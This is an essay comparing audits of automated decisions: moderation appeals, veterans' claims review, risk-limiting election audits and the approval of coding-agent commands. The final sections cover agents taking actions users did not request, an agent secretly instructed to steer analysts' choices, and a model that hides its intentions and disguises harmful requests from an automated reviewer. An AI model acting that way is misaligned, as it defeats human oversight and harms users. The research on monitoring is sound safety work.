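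Far fewer than 210 successful appeals would have justified a second look. Suppose users normally win 30% of their appeals, roughly the share across platforms in the EU, and the outcomes are independent. Five wins in a row for the same image would then happen by chance about once in 400, and ten in a row about once in 170,000. A rule that sent an image back to a reviewer after five straight wins would waste little time and would probably have caught the cartoon within its first few appeals.

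Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses enforcement against an image after a small number of successful appeals so that someone can review it again. Meta expected more of its teams to adopt it. The Board had also asked Meta to publish error rates for the banks under each policy, but Meta refused because it thought they would be confusing without context. It had also barred the Board from disclosing how many copies of the cartoon it had removed.

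### Who appeals, and who can't?

Appeals are useful evidence because the person affected often knows something the reviewer doesn't. The Oversight Board (2024) recommends that platforms let people explain when they appeal, for instance, that a post was satire. But the number of successful appeals is a poor measure of how many mistakes a system makes. If *W* people are wrongly blocked, a share *a* of them appeal and a share *s* of those appeals succeed, then

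successful appeals by wrongly blocked people = *W* × *a* × *s*.

If *W* is 40,000, *a* is 5% and *s* is 50%, the platform reverses 1,000 wrong decisions. If it then adds a more visible appeal button and *a* doubles, it reverses 2,000, although the software's accuracy hasn't changed. A platform could also halve its reversals by making appeals harder to file.

*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) treats successful appeals as mistakes a platform has conceded. They can therefore help set a minimum for the number of wrong decisions, provided few reversals were themselves mistaken. According to the paper, the platform has usually already upheld the decisions that independent dispute bodies overturn, so its own reversals leave out some errors.

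Even a determined user may not get a proper review. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that decides disputes under the EU's Digital Services Act, says in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that in the vast majority of disputes over suspended accounts, platforms don't supply the content it needs to review their decision.

The formula has no term for harmful cases that the system let through. EU law lets a person who reports an item contest a decision to leave it up, as *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) explains in relation to advertisements. But someone has to see the item, recognise the harm and persist. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) describes an AI-generated image of an Indian public figure on Instagram, which a user reported as pornography. Meta's system closed the report after 48 hours without a review, then automatically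 closed the user's appeal. Meta removed the image only after the user appealed to the Oversight Board and the Board selected the case.

Singh and colleagues explain that Bluesky's moderators usually see only posts that someone has reported or a system has flagged, so they can miss many harmful posts that draw no complaint. Of the 27 unsafe posts in the random sample, 17 belonged to categories that moderators mostly handle by hand, such as rudeness and threats. Bluesky had labelled none of those 17. The sample is small, and the true catch rate could be as high as about 16%, but even then most such posts would go unlabelled.

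Even fewer people are in a position to complain about a coding agent. If the safety check allows a command that deletes a colleague's branch, the agent continues its task, and the colleague may not notice for weeks.

### Systems or single posts?

*Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (Douek, 2022) argues that regulators rely too much on appeals because they picture content moderation as a kind of court, where a platform applies its rules to one post at a time and a fair hearing remedies a bad decision. Douek thinks this doesn't work at the scale and speed of online speech. The decisions that matter most come earlier, when a platform designs its systems, and correcting individual posts doesn't change those decisions. More rights of appeal would then produce "accountability theatre". Douek wants regulators to examine how platforms make these design choices.

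The cartoon case fits this argument well. The decision to put one image in a bank mattered most, and 210 correct rulings on appeal didn't undo it. An inspector who asked how images enter and leave the banks could have found the weakness without reading any appeals.

Kate Klonick, a legal scholar whose work Douek criticises, replied in the same journal with *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023). Klonick agrees that moderation is a system and that individual appeals are a weak way to change it, often coming too late and offering too little, but argues that anyone who wants to understand the system has to study individual decisions because they are part of it. The audits and compliance reports Douek proposes could also become theatre, Klonick adds, since organisations under observation may get better at hiding problems. Klonick's strongest objection is to letting a government agency enforce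 an undefined standard of "quality" over people's speech.

The two positions are closer than the tone of the exchange suggests, and both cases before the Board support a mix of the two. The cartoon's appeal figures should have been enough to prompt Meta to correct the bank, but it did so only after the Board had selected one user's post. In the breast cancer case, a single post drew attention to a kind of error that overall figures for nudity removals could easily have hidden. If awareness posts made up one in 10,000 of those removals, wrongly removing all of them would lower the classifier's precision, the share of its removals that are correct, by only 0.01 percentage points. A dashboard can't show a separate error rate for awareness posts until someone has thought to count them separately.

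Reviewing single cases is worth the effort only if it leads to wider changes, and it is hard to tell how often it does. Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, counts 326 recommendations that Meta had responded to by December 2025. Meta refused some of them, and its responses to others, like the one on audits, produced no published evidence.

### Turning a case into a category

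A case becomes useful to aggregate review when someone describes the mistake in general terms and then looks for others like it. For example, a reviewer could write "the nudity classifier removes medical images that the rules allow" rather than "this post should have stayed up," which applies to only one user. The platform can then sample such images, have people judge them and report how many it wrongly removed. The description has to be clear enough that two reviewers sort the same posts into the category, or the count will depend on who does the counting.

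*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) gives a small example from tests of AI judges that check whether an answer is faithful to its source documents. The researchers tried to induce a particular false claim in each answer, and an automatic label recorded whether the answer made that claim. If a judge flagged an answer that had avoided the claim, the flag counted as a false positive. The researchers read 25 of these apparent false positives and found no genuine false alarms. In 22 of them, the judge had correctly flagged a different error that the label didn't cover. Two more were mistakes in the label, and one was unclear. Tuning the judge to reduce these "false positives" would have made it worse.

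Reviewers can also use known cases to search for misses. Singh and colleagues took 336 images that Bluesky's software had labelled and found the most similar unlabelled post for each in a collection of 40 million. They then applied Bluesky's published rules for turning an image classifier's scores into labels. Among the posts that the rules also left unlabelled, two researchers identified 36 as unsafe. In 22 of them, a relevant score was below the threshold. In the other 14, the classifier had given high scores to features that the rules ignored, such as general suggestiveness. Bluesky could catch some of the 22 by lowering a threshold, but it would need a new rule to catch the 14. An overseer who tracked only the scores that the rules use would have seen no sign of those 14.

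The same approach could help the administrator of a coding agent. Suppose a colleague complains about a deleted branch, and the administrator decides to count every command that deletes branches on a shared server. In the invented log of 995,917 passed actions, 17 of which are harmful, perhaps 400 are commands of this kind, including 5 of the harmful ones. If the log includes the text of the commands, the administrator can read all 400 and may find all 5. A random sample of 400 passed actions would have less than a 1% chance of containing even one of the 17. The administrator would still need random checks or another complaint to find the other 12, which might involve leaked passwords or altered databases.

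## When has statistical review caught errors, and when has it only reassured?

Government offices have run random checks on their own decisions for decades, with mixed results. Two American programmes make a good comparison because both drew their samples at random. At the Board of Veterans' Appeals, lawyers reviewed a sample of draft rulings. The Board reported high accuracy for years, but the review made no measurable difference to appeals. In risk-limiting audits, election officials compare a sample of paper ballots with the machine count. These audits rarely find serious errors either, but a clean result from one is much better evidence.

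The Board's programme reviewed decisions by human judges, but it is relevant to automated decisions because the failure was in the review. Anyone who audits a classifier also has to choose which cases to sample, what to count as an error and how to respond to errors. In one way the Board had the harder job, because a memo to a judge corrects at most one draft, while fixing a classifier changes all its later decisions.

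### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The Board hears appeals from veterans who disagree with the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), usually about disability compensation. Veterans who lose there can appeal to the US Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims. The court can uphold or reverse the decision, but most often it sends the case back for the Board to decide again (a remand).

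In 1998 the Board set up a quality review programme to measure accuracy and reduce remands. A team of staff attorneys read a random sample of about 5% of draft decisions before the Board issued them. If they found a legal error, they wrote the judge a memo suggesting a correction.

The attorneys read drafts chosen at random, so the reviewed and unreviewed decisions should have been alike in every other respect, as in a randomised trial. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) used this to test the programme on nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. Review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court sent decisions back. One of the researchers, David Ames, had been chief of the review office.

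Meanwhile, the Board told Congress and the public that 91% to 95% of its decisions were accurate. *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), reports that when veterans appealed decisions the attorneys had passed as error-free, the court sent back nearly three-fourths of them.

### Can both figures be right?

An accuracy rate of 94% and a remand rate of nearly 75% need not conflict, because they describe different sets of cases. Veterans choose what to appeal, presumably weak decisions more often than sound ones. *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that the Board has recently made around 100,000 decisions a year. The Board counted 7,000 to 9,000 appeals to the court each year. If veterans appeal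 8% of decisions and the court sends back three-fourths of those, the returned cases make up 6% of all decisions. The Board's 94% could then be right if nearly all the unappealed decisions were sound.

Two findings count against this. SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an opinion article by two of the researchers, reports that the attorneys found defective reasoning one-sixth as often as the court did. Veterans' choice of what to appeal can't explain that gap, because the attorneys and the court judged the same decisions.

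The other finding is that errors were about as common among decisions nobody appealed as among all decisions, according to *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021), which cites the veterans' study. The two rates had to be fairly close, since unappealed decisions make up most of the total. But the finding does suggest that errors were not confined to appealed decisions.

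The court's standard is also open to question. Ridgway and Ames (2018) argue in *Misunderstanding Chenery* that the court's approach to review rests on a misreading of administrative law, and that most of its output is wasted effort. Ames, who had run the Board's quality review, was critical of both sides. The Board also objects to treating remands as errors, because most come from agreements between the parties that the court's clerk approves without a judge's ruling. It adds that the court reverses only one or two dozen decisions a year.

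Court officials told GAO that such an agreement generally involves an admission that VA made a factual or legal error, or that the case needs more information. About three-quarters of the recorded reasons for remand concern an inadequate explanation of the decision. A veteran whose case comes back for that reason may or may not be entitled to benefits, so the remand rate probably overstates how often the Board reached the wrong result.

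The programme still failed to meet its own goal of reducing remands, and the comparison is fair on that point because reviewed and unreviewed decisions went to the same court. But the review may have helped some veterans in ways that remands don't measure. For example, if the attorneys corrected wrong dates of eligibility and the court then returned those cases because of thin explanations, the comparison would show no benefit.

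### Why the review changed so little

Part of the answer is arithmetic. If attorneys review 5% of drafts and find an error in 6% of those, only three in every 1,000 decisions get a memo. Within the sample, the other 94% get no memo either. Suppose judges followed every memo, the court returned none of the corrected decisions, and it would otherwise have returned the faulted drafts as often as the rest. The court's return rate for reviewed decisions would then fall from 6% to about 5.6%, a drop of less than three times the typical chance variation in a sample of 30,000.

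The programme could have had a larger effect by finding more errors, but it defined errors leniently. By the time of GAO's review, the attorneys looked only for errors that the Board called "undebatable", out of respect for the judges' discretion. A majority of the attorneys and their chief had to agree on an error before anyone could tell the judge. Ho, Marcus and Ray add that reviewers' standards at one agency weakened over time without any formal change, and warn that pressure to report high accuracy can weaken standards in this way.

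Every error the attorneys recorded lowered the accuracy figure that the Board presented to Congress. Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the programme was probably ineffective by design, because reporting high accuracy conflicted with correcting errors. Ames later called the result "an essentially arbitrary number". In 2018 the Board issued 62% more decisions than the year before and still reported 94% accuracy. The Board's work could have improved, but such a lenient measure would be slow to show a decline in quality.

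The programme might also have made judges more careful in general. Ho and colleagues couldn't have detected this by comparing reviewed and unreviewed decisions, since both would have improved. But a large general improvement seems unlikely, because from fiscal year 2019 to 2022 the court still sent back, wholly or partly, over 80% of the cases that reached it.

### GAO's findings and what the Board did about them

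Curda describes an accuracy rate that was poorly supported. In fiscal year 2022, attorneys found errors in 144 of 1,779 sampled drafts from the newer of the Board's two appeal systems, so 91.9% were accurate, just short of the 92% target. One official calculated the rate, and nobody checked the calculation. The Board had lost the original error data for 2019 and 2020, and it gave GAO two versions of later data that officials couldn't reconcile.

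Judges were free to ignore the memos, and the Board didn't record whether they corrected the errors before the decision went to the veteran. The Board also hadn't analysed why the court returned so many cases. Officials said reducing remands wasn't their goal, although it had been one of the programme's original purposes.

The Board carried out two of GAO's four recommendations, according to later updates to GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023). Since December 2024, it has had written procedures for calculating the figure, now called the quality assurance rate, and for having a second official certify it. Judges have ten days to say whether they will correct an error, and the Board reports how many say yes. This is progress, though the reported number doesn't show whether the judges made the corrections.

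The other two recommendations were still open in GAO's March 2025 updates. One was to study the causes of common errors and remands, and the Board had hired a consultant for this. The other was to study whether judges decide consistently, which the Board rejected as a threat to judicial independence, though GAO had asked only for a study, not uniform decisions.

### When VA's software decides

VA also uses software to decide some claims for survivor benefits. It extracts data from documents such as death certificates, applies fixed rules, and generates a decision and a letter. *A VA system paid out millions in 'improper' claims* (Nieberg, 2026) reports that an outside check by VA's inspector general found at least $2.7 million in wrongly approved payments over a year. In one case, the system paid a family $22,692 two days after they applied. The veteran had died of pulmonary hypertension,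 but the software treated it as the ordinary hypertension for which VA had already accepted responsibility.

WHQR's *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims* (2026) reports that 8,000 of 8,100 automated decisions contained errors. FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* explains that the 8,000 decisions or letters left out findings in the claimant's favour and summarised the evidence incompletely. The WHQR headline is misleading because these omissions don't make the award wrong, although families need the missing information to decide whether to appeal. If every wrong payment were about as large as one family's, the $2.7 million in wrong payments would amount to roughly 120 payments, or 1.5% of 8,100. The same system could therefore have an error rate of 98% if incomplete decisions or letters count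 as errors, or 1.5% if only wrong payments do.

The inspector general's review found a specific fault that programmers can fix for all later claims. The Board's memos couldn't identify such a fault. The review found no wrongful denials, but the inspector general warned that the system might be producing them.

VA's claims of rising accuracy for disability benefits are harder to assess. A senior official told Congress in April 2026 that errors were decreasing. KSL's *As Veterans Affairs expands automation, it commits more errors on veterans' claims* reports that, in VA's data on appeals, errors in collecting evidence rose from over 66,000 in fiscal year 2021 to over 329,000 in 2026. VA denies that its automated tool causes errors. The counts can't resolve the dispute, because they also depend on how many decisions veterans challenge. But they come from different checks than the official accuracy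 rate, so anyone who relies on that rate has reason to ask why the two disagree.

### How a risk-limiting audit works

Vote counting is a simpler kind of automated decision. A scanner reads each paper ballot and adds it to a total. In a risk-limiting audit, officials compare randomly chosen ballots with the machine's results. They keep checking until the sample gives strong evidence that the reported winner really won, or until they have counted every ballot by hand.

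The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will stop before a full hand count when the reported winner actually lost. With a limit of 5%, a wrong result has at least a 95% chance of leading to a full count, which would correct it. The chance that a confirmed result is wrong also depends on how often machines get the winner wrong, and it is probably far lower than the risk limit, though the two are easy to confuse.

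The most efficient version is the ballot-comparison audit, in which officials check individual ballots against the machine's record of each one. Let *m* be the winner's lead as a share of all ballots. One misread ballot can inflate that lead by at most two votes, which happens when the machine gives the winner a vote that belonged to the loser. For the wrong candidate to have won, the machine must therefore have misread at least *m*/2 of the ballots. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, the number of matching ballots needed for a risk limit of *α* is *n* ≈ −2 ln(*α*)/*m*. In practice, auditors use a slightly larger sample:

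*n* ≈ −2*γ* ln(*α*)/*m*, where *γ* is about 1.04.

The extra 4% allows the audit to continue after an occasional two-vote discrepancy. Without it, a single one would force a full hand count.

| Winner's lead, as a share of ballots | Ballots to check at a 5% risk limit, if all match |
|---|---|
| 20% | about 31 |
| 5% | about 125 |
| 1% | about 620 |
| 0.1% | about 6,200 |

A sample of 125 ballots is enough to check a 5% lead in a county or a large state, because the total number of ballots hardly matters. A closer race requires a larger sample because fewer misread ballots could have changed the winner.

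After the June 2026 primary in Colorado, Boulder County had to check 289 of its roughly 100,000 ballots. Boulder County's *Official Results for 2026 Statewide Primary Election Posted following successful Risk-Limiting Audit* (2026) reports that a board of three Democrats and three Republicans found no discrepancies. At a risk limit of 3%, which Colorado used in 2022, 289 matching ballots are enough to confirm any contest with a lead of more than about 2.5% of the ballots. The timetable Boulder County (2026) published beforehand included a second round in case the first wasn't enough.

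Some states compare whole batches of ballots instead. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *November 5, 2024, Risk-Limiting Audit Report* covers 55 batches from 32 counties, in which officials found seven discrepancies, none larger than two votes. The Citizen's *Raffensperger Announces Primary Runoff Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2026) describes a larger audit in Georgia, where officials hand-counted 401 batches after a June runoff and their count matched the machines' on over 99.99% of votes. As the audit began, Georgia published a digital fingerprint of the file of machine totals, so anyone could check that officials hadn't later altered the totals to fit the hand count.

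Colorado's audits haven't caught a wrong winner. In 2022 several counties found discrepancies in a local race and needed a second audit round, but CPR News' *Colorado’s ballot counting machines tallied votes securely and accurately, post-election audit finds* (2022) reports that no audit in the state had ever led to a full recount. Small discrepancies usually come from auditors' mistakes. Colorado Department of State's *Statewide Bipartisan Post-Election Audit Complete* (2024) reports that no audit since 2017 has found a discrepancy caused by a voting system malfunction.

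Judged only by the errors they caught, these audits look no better than the Board's programme. The case for them is that they limit the chance of missing a wrong result. With a 3% risk limit, a wrong winner would survive the audit at most 3% of the time. The Board's programme had no such limit, and its attorneys found no error in most of the decisions that the court later sent back.

### What the election audits had and the Board lacked

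Both programmes used random selection, so it can't explain the difference. It did reveal the Board's failure, because without it Ho and colleagues would have had no fair comparison. Election officials go further by making the selection public. *Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 General Election* (Pennsylvania Department of State, 2026) describes how, in November 2026, ten department employees took turns rolling ten-sided dice on a livestream to produce the number that determines which batches counties must count.

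A more important difference is that the paper ballot exists independently of the count, so a fault in the software that adds up votes can't change it. The Board's attorneys had no independent record of the right answer. They read the same file as the judge and asked whether the judge's reasoning was clearly wrong.

Some election audits lack fully independent evidence. CBS News' *Secretary of State finds few discrepancies in Georgia midterm election ballot audit* (2026) describes a review of ballot images that found 204 discrepancies among 4.2 million ballots. The review covered far more ballots than a hand-counted sample could, but if a scanner produced a false image, only the paper ballot would reveal it. Many Georgia voters use touch screens that print a readable list of their choices and a QR code, and the scanner counts the code. Comparing the list with the count can expose a wrong code,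 but an error in the list itself would be caught only if the voter noticed it.

Election auditors also know in advance what a discrepancy is. Unclear marks cause some disputes, but reading a ballot is much easier than deciding whether a judge adequately explained a medical finding. The Board couldn't have made its question that easy, but it could have kept its standard fixed and compared its reviewers' verdicts with the court's. Ho, Marcus and Ray recommend this kind of check.

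Finally, election officials must respond to a bad sample by checking more ballots and, if the evidence stays weak, count all of them. At the Board, a bad sample led to memos that judges could disregard. Two programmes are too few to show which of these differences matters most, but an independent record would not have helped the Board much if judges could still ignore it.

A company could audit a coding agent's safety check in the same way. It might claim that at most 1 in 1,000 passed commands is harmful, set a risk limit of 5%, and commit to restoring manual approval if the sample doesn't support the claim. Reviewers would check what each sampled command did to the files and ask the affected colleagues, rather than rely on the agent's description. A sample of about 3,000 commands with no harmful ones would confirm the claim.

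The company would also have to decide beforehand what happens after the first harmful command. A sample of about 4,700 with one harmful command supports the same claim, but if the company checked 3,000 and extended the sample only after finding one harmful command, it would have two chances to pass. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, it would pass about 8% of the time instead of 5%. Statisticians design risk-limiting audits to allow for repeated looks at the data, and the company would need a similar rule.

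### One wrong ballot and one wrong deletion

Even a well-designed audit of this kind would give a company less protection than it gives an election. In Texas, James Talarico won the 2026 Senate race by nearly 1.2 million votes out of about 10 million, according to Houston Public Media's *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election* (2026). For that result to be wrong, the machines would have had to misread nearly 600,000 ballots. A ballot-comparison audit with a 5% risk limit could rule this out if about 52 sampled ballots all matched their machine records.

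Suppose Boulder's scanners had misread 17 ballots. A sample of 289 would have had less than a 5% chance of including any of them. This is acceptable for an election, because 17 ballots can change a lead by at most 34 votes. In the invented log of a million commands, 17 harmful commands passed, and one of those might have wiped a production database.

An audit also comes too late to stop a deletion, whereas election officials keep the ballots until they have certified the result, so they can still correct a wrong count.

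The method suits harms that accumulate, such as needless blocks, wrongly paid benefits or a difference in removal rates between two groups of users. For these, a company can set a tolerable level and test whether the true figure is below it.

### Mashaw's due process and Power's comfort

The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw made the case for sampling decisions in the 1970s. The US Constitution requires "due process" before the government takes away a person's liberty or property. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that welfare recipients must get a hearing before losing their benefits. In an article on what he called the "management side" of due process, Mashaw argued that fairness in mass programmes also depends on how agencies manage the accuracy of their decisions.

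Ho, Marcus and Ray quote Mashaw's description of appeals as "mysteriously selective". A random sample avoids this selectivity and helps an agency separate isolated errors from those with a common cause. Mashaw also saw a drawback in reviewing every decision, because an agency that corrects all its errors one by one has less reason to fix the system that produces them.

In *The New Due Process*, Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer (2026) extend this argument to state courts, where companies with lawyers sue millions of unrepresented people over debts and rent. They want judges to draw out the relevant facts and courts to monitor and reduce their own errors. David Marcus also helped find that the Board's programme didn't work, but he evidently still supports management as a form of due process.

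The accounting scholar Michael Power was much more sceptical. In *The Audit Society* (1997), he argued that audits often reassure people without giving them much knowledge of the work itself. Auditors tend to check an organisation's own system of controls, and the organisation learns to keep records that an auditor can check. When an audit fails, people usually respond by asking for more auditing.

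The Board fits this description well, and so does its response to GAO. By 2025 it had improved its procedures for producing its figure, but it still had not done the studies of why decisions went wrong and whether judges were consistent. A kinder explanation is that writing a procedure takes less time than studying causes.

Power's argument is weaker against risk-limiting audits. Officials use these audits to reassure the public, but the paper ballots could prove the officials wrong, and a fixed rule determines what happens if they do. Mashaw's kind of review seems to need both features, and the Board's programme had neither.

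Sound evidence doesn't reassure everyone, though. After Boulder's audit found no discrepancies, the Republican representative on the county's certification board still declined to sign the results. He said his reasons had more to do with statewide election policies and his issues with Colorado's Secretary of State.

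## Should people approve each action or supervise an automated approver?

An audit comes too late to stop a harmful command, so a person or an automated system still has to decide beforehand whether to allow it. For coding agents, the developer used to make that decision. Since August 2026, Anthropic has been moving Claude Code's users to auto mode by default. Its main evidence for the change is an experiment that compared people and auto mode on the same dangerous commands.

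### 1,053 testers, one dangerous command each

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text on the screen had changed.

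The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved and allowed 6 that testers had blocked.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a block by either the tester or auto mode had been enough to stop a command, the two together would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. Testers caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so the commands that auto mode missed were probably harder for people to recognise too. For the pair to catch 95%, testers would have had to block 64 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed.

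Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The likely cause is falling attention, perhaps together with the low-prevalence effect, since people don't forget what a dangerous command looks like within one session. But the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest from the start.

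Anthropic sells the product that did better in this comparison, and it chose what to measure. The sample is large enough to limit the effect of chance (the confidence interval for the testers runs from about 12% to 16%). But the testers were paid to work on a staged project, so none of their own code was at risk. Some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage, while others may have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated.

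Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the result could mean that about one tester in seven reads every prompt, or that everyone reads about one prompt in seven. In the first case, an employer could identify the careful reviewers and give them the work. Showing each tester a second dangerous command would have helped distinguish the two cases.

Anthropic didn't report how many harmless commands the testers and auto mode blocked in these sessions. Auto mode's published rate of needless blocks, 0.4% in March, suggests it didn't reach 89% by blocking nearly everything. However, the 0.4% comes from other traffic and an earlier version.

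The 89% also applies only to clearly dangerous commands, and auto mode would have let the other 11% through, as the programmer and blogger Simon Willison pointed out. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests and found a miss rate of 81%.

These reservations cast more doubt on whether the two figures apply elsewhere than on the ranking. To match auto mode, developers working on their own code would have to catch these commands at more than six times the testers' rate.

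### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, using a model to grade those its safety systems had already flagged. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. The share was 2.4% among flagged auto mode sessions, and it was also lower than for manual sessions at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

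These percentages don't show which mode led to more harm overall, because that also depends on how many sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode. Suppose they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Out of 100,000 sessions of each kind, 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would then contain severe harm. Auto mode would have the higher rate of severe harm whenever its sessions were flagged more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. There is no reason to expect such a difference, but the two percentages are compatible with it.

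A more likely problem is that people choose the mode to suit the work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer accounts that Anthropic published, describes Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto. Kunsman normally uses auto mode but switches it off for work on production infrastructure and checks each action by hand. Anthropic recommends this for high-stakes changes. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more of the work that can go badly wrong, and so more severe harm, even if people review actions as well as auto mode does.

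Anthropic's results on prompt injection are weaker evidence about the approver than they look. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's Codex with Auto-review, 5.83% succeeded. But attacks on the same Anthropic models with no approver succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop.

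### Do people judge plans better than commands?

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes plan approval as moving oversight from individual steps to the overall strategy, where the company finds that users most want to exercise judgement.

Users could reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual steps without giving each step any more attention, because a plan contains many steps. If a user has a 3% chance of objecting to each step, independently of the others, the chance of objecting to at least one step in a plan of *n* steps is 1 − 0.97ⁿ, which is 39% for 16 steps. Users may well give each step more attention when they review a plan, but the two rates alone aren't enough to show this.

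People also reject plans for reasons that have little to do with safety. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. When asked why they intervene in an agent's work, 65% said it had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 34% said it was about to run a risky or destructive command. The second figure may be lower because risky commands come up less often. Still, a user who rejects a plan for being too complicated hasn't shown that they would notice a dangerous step in it.

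Developers who review finished work carefully don't seem to be more careful with approvals either. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. Chance could easily explain that difference. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents approved without close review more often than those who hadn't (70% against 43%), and the difference remained after adjusting for how much they used agents. The developers reported their own habits, and the sample wasn't representative.

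In October 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on larger choices that people could easily understand. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that 50 analysts used Claude Code to assess an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. Each analyst had to make four choices about method, such as how to measure productivity. For each choice, the researchers had secretly instructed the agent to argue for one of two reasonable options, picked at random.

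The analysts picked the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Those who had already stated a preference changed it in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed and in 6% when it agreed. Yet 52% of those who answered a questionnaire afterwards thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's.

UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI's position in 86% of cases* notes that the study covered a single task and that Anthropic had deliberately set up the agents to take sides. Both options were reasonable, so the analysts weren't wrong to follow the agent, and they might have resisted a bad option. But a person who approves an agent's plan is in much the same position, since the agent wrote the plan and can argue for it. That person may be exercising less independent judgement than they believe.

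A standing rule is an even larger choice because it settles many actions at once. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

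| How participants decided | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved or denied every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Decided only what a model referred to them | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Set rules in advance for four kinds of action | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Participants in Yan's experiment could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the action came up. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who were asked about every action. Perhaps having set rules made them feel protected, though the experiment can't establish why. It does show that moving a decision to a higher level doesn't necessarily improve it.

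The middle row matters for automated approval because there the model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants and spared them eight prompts. Even so, they blocked no larger a share of those actions than people who saw every prompt. With only 18 actions, nobody had time to get very tired, so reducing the number of prompts had little chance to help.

All three groups did far better than Anthropic's testers. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money, and more than a third of the actions were unrequested. Both differences should make review easier, but a designer can copy only the plain-language descriptions.

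What reviewers see may matter more than how much each decision covers. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested AI approvers on pairs of tasks that had the same request and command, but only one task in each pair was dangerous. Approvers that relied on the text blocked both the dangerous and the harmless versions. Adding a prediction of the command's effects reduced harm but not needless blocks, while showing its actual effects reduced both. People presumably face the same limit, since they can't tell identical commands apart by reading them carefully.

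Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line comparisons of the code before and after a change) were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets. These developers may just be more careful, but a diff also gives even a hurried reviewer something specific to check.

### The case for handing over routine approvals

OpenAI and Anthropic both argue that an automated reviewer should handle routine approvals and that people should step in when the stakes are high or the reviewer objects. They argue this partly because of what users do when they get too many prompts. The realistic alternative to automated review is often no review. In Anthropic's data, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. About half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some shell commands through, and many of these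 rules permit almost any code.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), practitioners made the same complaint. One said that approvals defeat the point of working faster "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". In the accompanying survey, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% skim them and 21% approve by default. A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time.

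The amount of work agents do also makes it harder for people to approve each action. According to Inc. Russia, an Anthropic study of its own staff found that by August 2026 its agents were working six hours for every hour its people worked, and that even a non-technical employee would need half the working day to read everything their agents produced. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that people can't approve every action in a long chain. It recommends human decisions at defined points, depending on an action's risk and reversibility, and says developers should use data on an agent's performance to decide when to relax approval.

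OpenAI also argues that an agent trying to finish a task has a reason to treat approval as an obstacle, whereas a separate reviewer only has to judge whether the action should run. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. They also warn that Auto-review offers no guarantees and doesn't protect against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look ordinary.

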